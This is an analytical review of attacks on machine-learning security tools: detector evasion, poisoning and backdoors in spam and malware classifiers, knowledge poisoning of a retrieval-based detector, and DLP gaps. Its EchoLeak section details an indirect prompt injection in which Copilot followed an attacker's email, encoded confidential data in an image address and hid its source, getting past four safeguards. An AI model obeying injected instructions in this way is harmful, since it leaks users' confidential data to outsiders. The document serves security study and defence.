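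Retraining clearly helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The convolutional network still caught 92% of attacks on the first day, and its accuracy fell mainly because of false alarms. The researchers had also altered the harmless traffic, which someone trying to evade a detector has no reason to do. The support vector machine's recovery is also surprisingly complete, with figures after retraining that match those from before the attack to three decimal places, on both days and for all three methods. A linear model's gradient depends only on its weights, so one would expect the attack to keep some of its effect unless the weights changed a great deal overnight. They may have, since the dataset's creators staged different kinds of attack on different days. Real office traffic would probably change less.

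The ordinary neural network never fully recovered, missing about 10% of the altered attacks after one retraining and 14% after two. elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that an update can also make a model vulnerable to inputs it used to classify correctly.

### The routes they concede

elShehaby and Matrawy's title makes a stronger claim than their conclusion. They identify three routes an attacker could realistically take, and write that these attacks "could potentially be lethal".

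The simplest way to evade a detector is to change traffic blindly. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) added between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets from infected computers inside an organisation, with no knowledge of the detector and no feedback. Retraining probably won't stop this method, because the method doesn't use gradients. But it is unreliable and can make an attack easier to detect.

Attackers can also watch for indirect signs of the detector's reaction, such as slower responses or dropped packets. These signs vary with network load, and collecting them takes time, during which administrators may notice the activity.

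The remaining route is a transfer attack. Debicha and colleagues (2023) trained substitute models on traffic captured from infected machines, then changed the timing, packet counts and sizes of malicious traffic to fool those models. They assumed the attacker had half of the real detector's training data, an assumption elShehaby and Matrawy consider unrealistic.

### Attacks designed for outsiders

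In several recent studies, researchers claim to overcome these obstacles. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes an attacker who makes small random changes to traffic and records indirect signs of the detector's response, namely response times, dropped packets, and processor and memory use. Statistical tests then pick out the features that seem to provoke a reaction, which in this experiment were a flow's duration, its total packets, and its packets and bytes per second. Altering these features cut one detector's accuracy from 99.25% to 48% and its detection rate from 97% to 44%.

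This is weak evidence about real networks. An outsider can time responses but can't normally see the detector's processor load. The detector was a single model that the researchers trained on the same simulated 2018 dataset. Their final attack also changes each feature separately, although packets per second is total packets divided by duration, so it can produce a combination that no real connection could have. elShehaby and Matrawy list the attack among those that alter real traffic, which seems too generous.

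*PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) solves the consistency problem by building the traffic one packet at a time. Its attack chooses each packet's length, delay and flags, then recalculates the flow's statistics so the numbers always agree. It learns by trial and error, and is rewarded for moving the detector towards a harmless verdict and penalised for straying from the original attack's speed. Across six types of detector and five kinds of attack, it evaded detection 92.78% of the time on average. But the reward depends on the detector's probability scores, which an outsider doesn't receive, and training takes about 4,000 rounds. The researchers also judged whether an attack still worked by how closely its traffic resembled the original, without carrying it out. The speed of the altered password-guessing traffic differed from the original by 40% to 76% on average, depending on the detector.

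*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most serious challenge to elShehaby and Matrawy. Its method, NetMasquerade, needs no probability scores because many detectors sit directly in the path of traffic and drop whatever they judge malicious. An outsider can send harmless data with the same packet sizes and timing as a planned attack, and if the other end responds, the detector let the traffic through.

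NetMasquerade starts with a language model that Liu and colleagues trained on more than a million flows from a real internet backbone. The model learns which packet sizes and delays, rather than words, usually follow one another in harmless traffic. A second model decides where to change a malicious flow, and the first fills in a typical delay or an extra packet. The attack makes at most ten changes and leaves the original packets' contents alone. Discarded packets normally ruin an attack, but here the receiving computer discards the extra ones, which leaves the attack intact.

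Liu and colleagues replayed recorded attacks against six detectors from published research, sending actual packets. The attacks included scanning, flooding, botnet traffic and attacks on websites. The table compares NetMasquerade with two blind methods that made the same number of changes.

| Detector | Random delays | Random delays and extra packets | NetMasquerade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 10.9% | 52.2% | 98.8% |
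| FlowLens | 18.0% | 52.9% | 97.2% |
| NetBeacon | 19.4% | 39.2% | 98.1% |
| Recurrent neural network | 12.6% | 44.9% | 97.8% |
| Network using flow statistics | 22.2% | 50.3% | 96.3% |
| Kitsune | 11.7% | 41.6% | 91.8% |

NetMasquerade's average success rate was 96.65%, and its lowest for any pairing of attack and detector was about 75%. The blind methods did much worse, which supports elShehaby and Matrawy's view that such methods are unreliable. But as with the Cylance bypass, succeeding about half the time would be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

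The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they assume different detectors. elShehaby and Matrawy describe a system that reports to staff and gives the sender no response. Liu and colleagues describe one that blocks traffic, which they say is the default for open-source detectors placed in the traffic's path. Blocking can stop an intrusion before anyone reads an alert, but it also gives attackers the feedback they need. An organisation could make this feedback less clear by delaying some blocks, much as Facebook withholds immediate verdicts from spammers, but more of each attack would get through.

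Probing also leaves traces, since an attacker might send several thousand test flows. In the cases Liu and colleagues plotted, training took roughly 300 to 420 rounds, with up to ten test flows in each. If defenders retrained the model daily, the attacker would have to keep probing, although each probe would test the current model. The targets were research systems in a laboratory, so it is unknown how well the method works against a commercial product that staff are monitoring.

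### Transfer attacks and simpler defences

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of transfer attacks. Alatawi used eight methods to alter attacks so that they would evade a neural network, then tested them on 15 detectors, including that network. The study used 6.3 million records from a merged collection of traffic datasets. The average detection rate fell from 87% to 67% on a test set that mixed altered and unaltered attacks. Those figures imply that about 56% of the altered attacks got through, which agrees with the paper's section on defences, but its abstract gives 41%.

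Alatawi's best defence combined adversarial training with an ensemble of models that decide together, and it cut the attackers' success rate to 3%. An ensemble without adversarial training helped little because its members shared the same weaknesses. However, Alatawi changed only the features and never built packets, and the defence faced the same eight attack methods it had trained on. Another of Alatawi's models could identify, with 97% accuracy, which of the eight methods had produced an altered record. The methods evidently leave distinctive marks on the data, which the defence may have learned to spot. An attacker who worked with real packets might not leave them.

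ElShehaby and Matrawy, who argue that evasion is impractical, have also asked whether such defences are worth the trouble. Their paper *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* compares about 2,200 neural network configurations, varying the number of layers and features and the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. Deeper networks were easier to fool. More features generally helped the attacker too, although networks with 12 features did worse than those with 30 in some tests.

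The best design was a network with one hidden layer, 30 features and the ReLU function, which outputs zero for any negative input. Under the strongest attack, fewer than 30% of attempts succeeded against it, compared with more than 50% against deep networks that used the same function, all 123 features and adversarial training. The simple network also trained in about eight seconds and classified ordinary traffic nearly perfectly.

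The advice to use fewer features is sound, since it removes things an attacker can manipulate and barely reduces accuracy. The advice about ReLU is more doubtful. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute its benefit to gradient masking, where the attack can't calculate a useful direction. An attacker who searches without gradients, as NetMasquerade does, may still find the network's mistakes, but they tested only gradient-based attacks. They also didn't apply adversarial training to the simple network, so their results don't show whether a buyer should use both. Alatawi's results offer some independent support for simplicity, since a network with one hidden layer, also using ReLU, was among the most robust of the undefended detectors.

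### Failure without an evader

A detector can become unreliable even if nobody tries to fool it. Suppose a company's network never carries large uploads at night, and the detector learns to treat such uploads as theft. The company then begins backing up its files to a cloud service at 2 a.m. The detector raises an alarm every night, and staff learn to ignore it. An intruder who copies files out at 2 a.m. would then probably go unnoticed, even without altering any packets.

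This is concept drift. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) gives a formal version for one kind:

P_old(y | x) ≠ P_new(y | x)

Here x is the traffic's features and y is the correct label, harmless or malicious. An upload that was probably theft before the change is probably a backup after it. The traffic itself can also change, for instance when staff adopt video-call software that is new to the detector. Attacks change as well, so drift can cause both false alarms and missed threats. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and only "partly adversarial", because the background traffic changes along with the attacks.

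Regular retraining is therefore necessary whether or not it also stops evasion. It needs correct labels, so somebody usually has to investigate alerts. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites a malware detector that got worse after updating itself using its own unverified verdicts. Retraining also gives attackers an opening to corrupt the training data. The simulated datasets behind most of the studies above provide little evidence about drift, since they cover staged behaviour over short periods, such as the three days of elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment.

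### What "impractical" leaves out

elShehaby and Matrawy make a good case that an outsider would struggle to evade a well-maintained detector that gives no feedback. Their argument also fits the lack of evidence that real attackers compute gradients. But their conclusion concerns one way of defeating the model, and data can leave by several others.

An employee with permission to read confidential files can steal them without disguising any packets. Copying the files to a personal cloud account with an ordinary browser may produce the same flow statistics as legitimate work. Much the same is true for an intruder using that employee's stolen password. An insider can steal data without knowing anything about the detector, so this threat remains even though elShehaby and Matrawy reasonably consider attackers unlikely to have inside knowledge of it.

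A detector analyses only the traffic that passes its sensors. If an employee at home downloads customer records straight from a cloud service to a laptop, none of that traffic crosses the office network. Even where the sensors cover a connection, a detector that relies on packet sizes and timing can't distinguish a customer database from a batch of holiday photographs of the same size. Organisations need other controls for these cases, such as limits on which records each account can open and logs kept by the cloud service.

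## Attackers who corrupt the training data of spam and malware filters

Spam filters and malware detectors need regular retraining, and much of their training data comes from outsiders, including attackers. Google has reported repeated attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter by corrupting this data. In laboratory tests, researchers have used corrupted training data to make malware detectors accept almost any file that carries a secret mark. Retraining can disrupt attempts to evade intrusion detectors, but each round also gives attackers another chance to corrupt the data.

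### Spam marked as legitimate

Gmail users can report a message as "not spam" when the filter wrongly sends it to the spam folder. Spammers can report their own mail the same way. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report massive amounts of spam as legitimate to mislead the filter. Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

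The word-counting filter described earlier shows why this could work. A message with two words, each twenty times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, scored about 6 against a threshold of 4. Suppose the filter learned those words from 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, and each word appeared in 200 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones. Spammers now add 100 messages that contain both words and are marked as legitimate. Each word then appears in 110 of 1,100 "legitimate" messages, so it is only twice as common in spam. The same message now scores about 1.4 and goes through. The spammers supplied less than 5% of the training data. Gmail is harder to mislead because it combines a reputation system with several models.

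Bursztein recommends three safeguards. Developers should limit how much any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute to the training data, run the retrained model alongside the old one on the same traffic to compare results, and refuse to launch a model that misclassifies a "golden" set of known attacks and normal messages. In the example, accepting only one report per account would force the spammers to use 100 accounts. This would raise their costs but not stop them, since Bursztein notes that criminals routinely buy and sell accounts. He does not say how much mail the four attempts involved or whether any of them worked.

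### Shared malware feeds

Malware detectors need far more labelled files than most firms can collect alone. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) put the number at tens to hundreds of millions. Security firms often get these files from platforms such as VirusTotal, which accept uploads from anyone. The firms then use antivirus engines' verdicts as training labels, so their detectors can learn other products' mistakes.

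MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records an incident of this kind from 2020. Researchers at the antivirus firm McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many samples in a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. They came from a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code. Most of them would not run, but several vendors began classifying them as the ransomware.

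MITRE concludes in its record that the variants poisoned the data that models use to recognise this family, but it identifies no model that got worse. The person responsible is unknown, and someone testing the rewriting tool might have left the same traces. The incident does show that broken files can be labelled malicious in bulk.

Trend Micro's *New Research Reveals How Adversarial Attacks Can Subvert Machine Learning Systems* describes malware called PTCH_NOPLE that caused some machine-learning systems to produce more false positives, though Trend Micro gives no figures. The malware modifies dnsapi.dll, a standard Windows file. Because an infected copy is still mostly the original file, a model trained on infected copies can come to treat the file's normal contents as signs of malware. The malware's author may not have intended to affect training data, since altering a system file is useful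 to malware anyway.

*Trust Under Siege*, a 2026 study by Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, tested whether an attacker could deliberately get apps falsely labelled. The researchers took harmless Android apps and added a tiny, inactive piece of known malware that antivirus signatures recognise. They uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, and all were flagged, by an average of 13 out of 62 engines. As a check, they repackaged 20,284 apps without adding anything, and no engine flagged any of them. Common Android detectors never examine the part of the app that contained the fragment, so a model trained on these apps would be given a harmless app's features with a malicious label.

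To avoid polluting VirusTotal, Lan and colleagues simulated the next stage by adding mislabelled apps to their own training set of about 33,000. After they added five altered copies of TikTok, four of the five detectors flagged the genuine app in every run, and the fifth flagged it in 80% of runs, with the alarm threshold set to flag 1% of harmless apps. At a stricter setting of 0.1%, the rate varied from 0% to 90%. Overall detection barely changed, so a routine accuracy test would have missed the problem. Lan and colleagues suggest that a vendor could protect TikTok by keeping a list of trusted developers' digital signatures, but a small developer is less likely to be on such a list.

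Another defence compares each training file's label with the labels of the most similar files and removes files whose labels don't match. It mostly failed because the poisoned copies resembled one another and had the same label. With 100 poisoned copies and the 1% setting, detectors still flagged TikTok in at least 90% of runs. Even without an attack, the defence's strict setting cut one detector's detection rate from 66.8% to 18.5% or less.

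### A secret mark that makes malware pass

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker trains into a model. The attacker gives a set of harmless files an unusual combination of properties and submits them to a shared feed. The antivirus engines correctly label them harmless. Because the combination appears only in harmless files, the model learns during training to treat it as strong evidence of safety. The attacker later gives malware the same combination so that the model will classify it as harmless. Cylance's model had a similar bias towards text from a game, but attackers found that bias rather than creating it.

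If F is the model trained on clean data and F_b is the backdoored one, the attacker wants

F_b(x) = F(x) for ordinary files, and F_b(x with the mark) = harmless

The first condition keeps the backdoor hidden, because the model behaves normally for everyone else.

Severi and colleagues tested this on a public collection of 600,000 labelled Windows programs, half of them malicious. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's verdict, to choose a mark that set 8 of the 2,351 features to specific values. When they marked 6,000 harmless files, 1% of the training data, a detector built from decision trees recognised fewer than 3% of marked malicious files on average. The original model had recognised all of them. Accuracy on unmarked files fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so the backdoored model would probably pass a test on a golden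 dataset.

That result assumes an attacker who can set any feature, but only 17 features were practical to change in real Windows programs. With that restriction, the detector still recognised 56% to 83% of marked malware, depending on the type of mark. Marking real files also broke some of the malware, and 61% to 66% of it still worked. An attacker who was limited to the 17 features, a fifth of the training data and a substitute model did worse still, reducing recognition by only about 11% at the same poison rate, or 40% after poisoning 4% of the data.

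Scale is another obstacle, since one percent of a commercial training set of 100 million files is a million files. A vendor might well notice a million harmless uploads with the same odd combination of properties. However, Severi and colleagues found that smaller shares also worked when the attacker fully controlled the features.

### Filtering out the poison

Severi and colleagues found that an isolation forest, an algorithm that looks for data points unlike the rest, worked very well against obvious marks. It removed all 6,000 poisoned files and restored recognition of marked malware to 99%. It also removed about 11,000 harmless files, a small share of a collection of 300,000. But it removed only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files when the mark copied a combination of values already common in harmless programs. That mark was much weaker, with 83% of marked malware still recognised, so the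 attacker had to choose between a strong backdoor and one that was hard to detect.

In October 2026, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues showed in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* that an attacker can largely avoid this choice. They poisoned 1% of the training data, varied the values in the mark, and compared marking harmless files at random with marking those that most resembled malware. The table gives results on the newer of their two datasets, from 2024, and its last column applies to the files that resembled malware.

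| Values used in the mark | Marked malware that passed, random files | Marked malware that passed, malware-like files | Poisoned files removed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 15.7% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Values with little influence on the verdict | 15.4% | 99.0% | 100% |
| The same, but values that often occur together | 11.4% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Values near the top of the normal range | 9.7% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
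| Combination copied from harmless files | 7.2% | 72.3% | 2.6% |

The third row is the worrying one, because the backdoor worked almost every time and the filter left about 90% of the poison in place. Two other filters also missed most of the files poisoned with this kind of mark. On the older dataset the filter found even less of the poison, about 1%, but the attack succeeded only 79% of the time.

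The results for random files are more reassuring. An attacker who doesn't know which harmless files the model finds hard to classify gets little from a backdoor on the newer data, where at most 17% of marked malware passed under any method Utomo and colleagues tried. Their attacker also chooses the mark's features and values using a model trained on the clean data, which an outsider would have to approximate. The researchers changed only the lists of features, built no marked programs, and tested one type of model. They also don't report success rates after filtering, though an attack that keeps 90% of its poisoned files would probably still work.

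### Poisoning a detector that looks things up

Some newer tools consult a collection of documents each time they make a decision, so an attacker can poison those documents without waiting for the tool to be retrained. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* tests an intrusion detector of this kind. The detector describes each network connection in words and finds the five most similar entries in a knowledge base of 2,000 labelled past connections. A language model then uses those entries to decide whether the new connection is harmless or one of nine kinds of attack.

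The simulated attacker added descriptions of real attacks and labelled them harmless. These entries closely match new attacks, so the detector retrieves them when it should raise an alarm. The defence compares each entry with the typical member of every category and moves it down the ranking if it is labelled harmless but looks more like an attack. The table shows the F1 score averaged over all ten categories.

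| Share of poisoned entries | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

The paper reports that the defended detector recovers 100% of its pre-attack performance at 1% poisoning, but only 57% at 30% poisoning. The undefended detector kept 62% at 30% poisoning, so the defence made performance slightly worse. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that demoting suspicious entries also pushes useful ones out of the top five. They had calibrated the defence on a clean knowledge base, which a real victim might not have.

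The detector was also weak to begin with. XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, scored 0.678 on the same connections. One or two poisoned entries had no effect, because the detector reads five at a time and the genuine ones outweigh them. Reading several entries also limited prompt injection through an altered entry, which changed the verdict at most 2.4% of the time when the detector read five entries, but 35% to 55% of the time when it read one.

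### Why false alarms matter as much as misses

Poisoning that raises false alarms can let malware through, just as a backdoor can. When Lan and colleagues mislabelled 5% of the training data, one neural network's false positive rate at 95% detection rose from 2.1% to 6.9%. In the earlier example of a million files a day, false alarms would rise from about 21,000 to 69,000. An organisation that couldn't cope would have to raise the threshold for flagging files, and an attacker could then get malware through without disguising it. With false positives held at 1%, the poisoning cut the same network's detection rate from 90.3% to 77.7%.

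The effect of poisoning depends heavily on the model. When set to keep catching 95% of malware, a detector built from decision trees saw its false-positive rate rise only from 0.6% to 1.0%, and at 1% poisoning the changes were small for most detectors. Lan and colleagues' claim that 1% is enough to disable a detector is based mainly on results for the neural network at its strictest setting.

People can also respond to false alarms by turning the tool off, so the organisation loses all of its detections, or by exempting whatever keeps triggering it. If a product keeps flagging a Windows file such as dnsapi.dll, an administrator may set it to ignore any file with that name, and an infected copy then passes. Exempting only files that match the genuine file's fingerprint avoids this.

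In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the open-source spam filter SpamBayes useless. An attacker could also make it block legitimate messages of their choice. Bursztein reports that criminals use feedback systems against competitors in a similar way, and advises developers never to penalise content based on user reports alone.

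### How often it happens

Of the real incidents above, only the Gmail campaigns clearly involved attackers trying to skew a security model. None of the incidents has a reported measurement of the damage. Backdoors in malware detectors are so far known mainly from experiments.

Poisoning may be uncommon. An attacker planting a backdoor has to prepare it, guess which features the target uses, and wait for the next retraining. Padding a file or recolouring a logo is much easier. Misreporting spam is also easier than planting a backdoor, which may explain why Google sees it regularly.

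A successful attack would be hard to notice, so there may have been more attempts on Gmail than the four that Google noticed. MITRE ATLAS lists the 2016 poisoning of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse. Microsoft withdrew Tay within 24 hours because everyone could see the result. A backdoored malware detector would still classify ordinary files correctly, and each program that got through because it carried the attacker's mark would look like an ordinary miss. To find the cause, an investigator would have to spot the mark that the missed programs shared and then find it among millions of harmless training files. Vendors also have little reason to publicise a poisoned product.

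## Confidential data in an AI office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It answers questions and drafts documents using the mail and files that the user's account can open, so it routinely handles confidential data. A fault called EchoLeak, which became public in June 2025, allowed an outsider to send an employee an email that made Copilot pass confidential data back. A second fault, which came to light in early 2026, involved no attacker. Copilot summarised emails that companies had labelled confidential and had told it not to use.

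### How an email could make Copilot leak data

When a user asks Copilot a question, it searches the organisation's data for relevant material, adds what it finds to the prompt, and has a language model write the answer. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), it searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Ravia's team at Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, discovered the EchoLeak flaw. Outsiders can't log in to Copilot, but they can add to the data it searches by emailing an employee, and Copilot may later read that email alongside internal documents.

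The attack was an indirect prompt injection. The attacker's email contained instructions written as ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions. It wrote the most sensitive information in its input into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software tried to load the image, it sent the address, including the data, to the attacker's server.

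Microsoft had several safeguards against this, and the attack got past each of them.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it did not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep text containing instructions for the model away from it | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Link redaction | Remove links to outside websites from Copilot's answers | The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but not another valid one |
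| Content security policy | Let the page load images only from approved sites | One approved site, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch content from any address |
| Source mentions | Show the user which documents the answer came from | The model obeyed an instruction to leave the email out |

Only the classifier, which Microsoft calls XPIA (for cross-prompt injection attack), was a machine-learning security tool. Ravia blames its failure partly on a shortage of training data, since injections can take any subject, tone or language and there are few good collections of real ones. He says such emails are inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect. Companies constantly receive messages asking somebody to gather documents, and a classifier strict enough to catch this one would probably also hide much legitimate mail from Copilot.

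Link redaction and the content security policy were fixed rules that failed because they were incomplete. The fourth safeguard depended on the model the attacker was already manipulating.

Four layered safeguards protect far less if an attacker can work on them separately. Suppose each takes about 100 attempts to beat. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about 100 million attempts, while one who can beat them in turn needs about 400. Ravia's team worked on the safeguards in turn. It found a form of link that the redaction missed, switched from links to images so that nobody had to click, and then searched the approved sites for one that would pass on the request. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot.

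Journalists and researchers accurately call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack, since the employee didn't have to click anything. But the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Goldman describes Copilot scanning mail in the background, whereas Ravia describes retrieval in response to a question, as does *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Ravia's team improved the chances of retrieval by sending one long email covering many everyday office topics.

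The attack could reach only what Copilot had loaded for that conversation, meaning the chat history, the documents it had retrieved, and background details such as names. One successful attack would therefore have exposed the most sensitive part of whatever the employee was working on, not the whole mailbox. If the malicious email stayed in the mailbox, it could presumably have worked again on a later question.

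### Severity, repair and Microsoft's account

EchoLeak's official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both scores come from the same formula with different settings. The lower score is based on a setting for damage that stays within the flawed component, and changing only that setting would raise it to 8.6. The higher score seems more apt because the danger was that text in an outsider's email could reach internal files.

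Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May, and completed the repair that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Goldman quotes Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, who said that five months was very long for such a repair. He said the delay was partly because the problem was new, and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

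Microsoft told Goldman that Aim's report let it fix the issue "before our customers were impacted". Ravia also knew of no affected customers, and in the record reproduced by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, the US agency CISA lists exploitation as "none". Nobody has published evidence to the contrary, but outsiders can't check Microsoft's statement, because only Microsoft could search its systems for signs of the attack. Reddy and Gujral note that a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. They also call EchoLeak the first known case of somebody weaponising prompt injection to steal data from a working AI product, but that overstates it, because Aim demonstrated a theft and there is no sign that a criminal carried one out.

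Ravia writes that, as far as his team knew, neither an administrator's settings nor a user's caution could have prevented the attack. A company using Copilot depended entirely on Microsoft for protection, and it didn't know about the risk until June 2025.

Researchers found similar flaws before and after. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one found in Copilot in February 2024. It also began with an email, but the victim had to click a link, and Microsoft fixed it that July. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which needed one click on a specially made link. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) lists emails and authentication codes among the data at risk. The codes are especially useful to an intruder who already has a stolen password. According to Microsoft's advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, the company has fully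 dealt with the flaw and users need do nothing.

Each repair closed one route, but the conditions that allowed the attacks remained. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls these conditions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. He had already seen attacks of this kind on a dozen products. An office assistant that reads mail meets the first two conditions by design, so its safety depends heavily on blocking the third.

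### Confidential emails summarised by mistake

Many organisations mark sensitive emails and documents with labels such as "confidential". They then set data-loss-prevention (DLP) policies, which are rules about what people and software may do with material that carries a given label or contains a given kind of data. A policy can block an employee from emailing a customer list to an outside address, or keep labelled material out of Copilot's answers.

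In early 2026, a fault in the "work" tab of Copilot Chat, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324, caused that exclusion to fail for some emails. Knutsson's *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* reports that Copilot summarised labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders even where a DLP policy should have prevented it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the Inbox seems to have been unaffected, and that Microsoft blamed "a code issue" in its notice.

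The published accounts disagree about what happened on 21 January 2026. Knutsson writes that Copilot began reading the emails that day, whereas ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that the problem was first spotted then. If ITPro is right, the fault could have started earlier. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February and later said it had deployed a configuration update to business customers worldwide. It did not disclose how many organisations the fault affected, but it classed the notice as an advisory, which usually means a limited problem.

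Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The emails were the user's own drafts and sent messages, and Copilot returned their content to that user. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that data reached a colleague or an outsider.

Microsoft also said that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", which is harder to accept in full. The access controls did hold, but customers had configured a policy to keep this material out of Copilot, and Copilot used it anyway. Microsoft conceded that this did not match the intended experience. The distinction matters to a company that excludes emails from Copilot for reasons other than hiding them from their own authors. An employee might paste a summary into an unlabelled document, where the label's protection would no longer apply. The exclusion also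 limits what an injected instruction could steal, because an attack like EchoLeak can only take what Copilot has loaded.

A coding error, not a classification mistake, caused Copilot to skip an ordinary rule, so testing the classifiers' accuracy would not have revealed the error. A customer could have found it by labelling a harmless test email as confidential, saving a copy in each folder and asking Copilot about it.

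Excluding confidential files from Copilot also takes some care. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a "Highly Confidential" label doesn't necessarily stop Copilot. (Purview is Microsoft's set of data protection tools.) Somebody has to write a rule that applies to Copilot specifically, or use a label that withholds the file rights Copilot needs. He also warns that information can leak through citations, file titles and files that users upload into a prompt, even with the rule in place. A title such as "Redundancy plan, Leeds office" can give away the secret on its own.

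### How data-loss-prevention tools recognise sensitive data

A label helps only if somebody has applied it. If a file or message has no label, a DLP tool has to determine from the content whether it is sensitive, using patterns, fingerprints or trained classifiers.

Pattern matching works well for data with a fixed format. A rule for payment cards can look for 16 digits and then apply the checksum built into card numbers, which only one in ten random numbers passes. Nearby words such as "expiry" make it more likely that a match is a real card number. Patterns are precise and easy to explain, but they can't recognise a merger plan, which has no standard format.

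Fingerprints find copies of particular documents. The simplest method stores a code calculated from the whole file, and changing one character defeats it, as with the simplest antivirus signatures. A better method stores a code for every overlapping run of, say, five words, and measures

match = (runs shared with the protected document) / (runs in the protected document)

A 1,000-word contract has 996 runs of five consecutive words. Changing one word in the middle affects five of them, so 991, or 99.5%, still match. But if every fifth word is changed, 200 in all, no runs match. Some tools therefore also record words that are close together but not adjacent. *A Learning oriented DLP System based on Classification Model* (2023), which reviews these techniques, reports that this method can still recognise data after it has been altered.

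Trained classifiers learn from examples to recognise kinds of document, such as contracts or medical records, and then score new documents. They can recognise a sensitive document that nobody has registered. The same review describes an early system that used support vector machines to separate an organisation's private documents from its public ones. It could not distinguish between levels of sensitivity, such as confidential and top secret.

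AI assistants make confidential data harder to recognize even when nobody intends to deceive. A summary of a contract conveys its substance in different words, so few of the original word sequences remain to match. A classifier is more likely to recognize the contract, because a summary still reads somewhat like one, but a two-line answer to a question gives the classifier very little text to judge.

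*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) argues that DLP systems are effective when a leak is recognisable from its content or from a policy breach at a particular boundary, but that they were not designed for a hijacked AI agent that sends data through a legitimate encrypted channel. EchoLeak was close to this case, because the request carrying the data went to one of Microsoft's own services. The paper proposes checking whether the agent should have performed the action at all. This is sensible, although the paper's own system is built for agents on research supercomputers, not office software.

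### Few public tests against disguise

Anyone who wants to get data past a DLP tool can disguise it, for example by spelling out numbers or changing how the text is encoded. Few public tests measure how well the tools detect disguised data, and none of those below tested the trained classifiers in a leading commercial DLP product against a determined insider. *Do Data Loss Prevention Systems Really Work?* describes itself as the first experimental analysis of such systems. It evaluated four systems, including how easily people could get round them, and found considerable weaknesses.

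AV-TEST, a German testing laboratory, compared products on seven German types of personal data, using files with varied formatting and with both correct and false extensions. Kaspersky's product found all of the data and raised no false alarms. Office 365's built-in protection found just under 25% of the data in three of the seven types, and also flagged several harmless files. Microsoft has since renamed Office 365 and changed its data protection tools, so the result is weak evidence of how Purview performs today. The test's disguises were also mild, since separators and file extensions vary by accident in any office.

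Newer tests mostly concern tools for finding personal data in text. *PerceptFence* (2026) presents a system for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, and compares it with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool. The test used personal numbers whose digits had been split up or replaced with lookalike characters, and counted a number as exposed if at least 70% of it survived. Presidio neutralised 18.3% of the numbers, while PerceptFence, which restores the text to a standard form before looking for matches, neutralised 82.8%. The paper acknowledges that Presidio isn't claimed to reassemble deliberately split digits. The result shows that plain pattern-matching does poorly on disguised numbers and that a simple cleaning step helps a lot, but it doesn't show that PerceptFence is the better tool for ordinary text.

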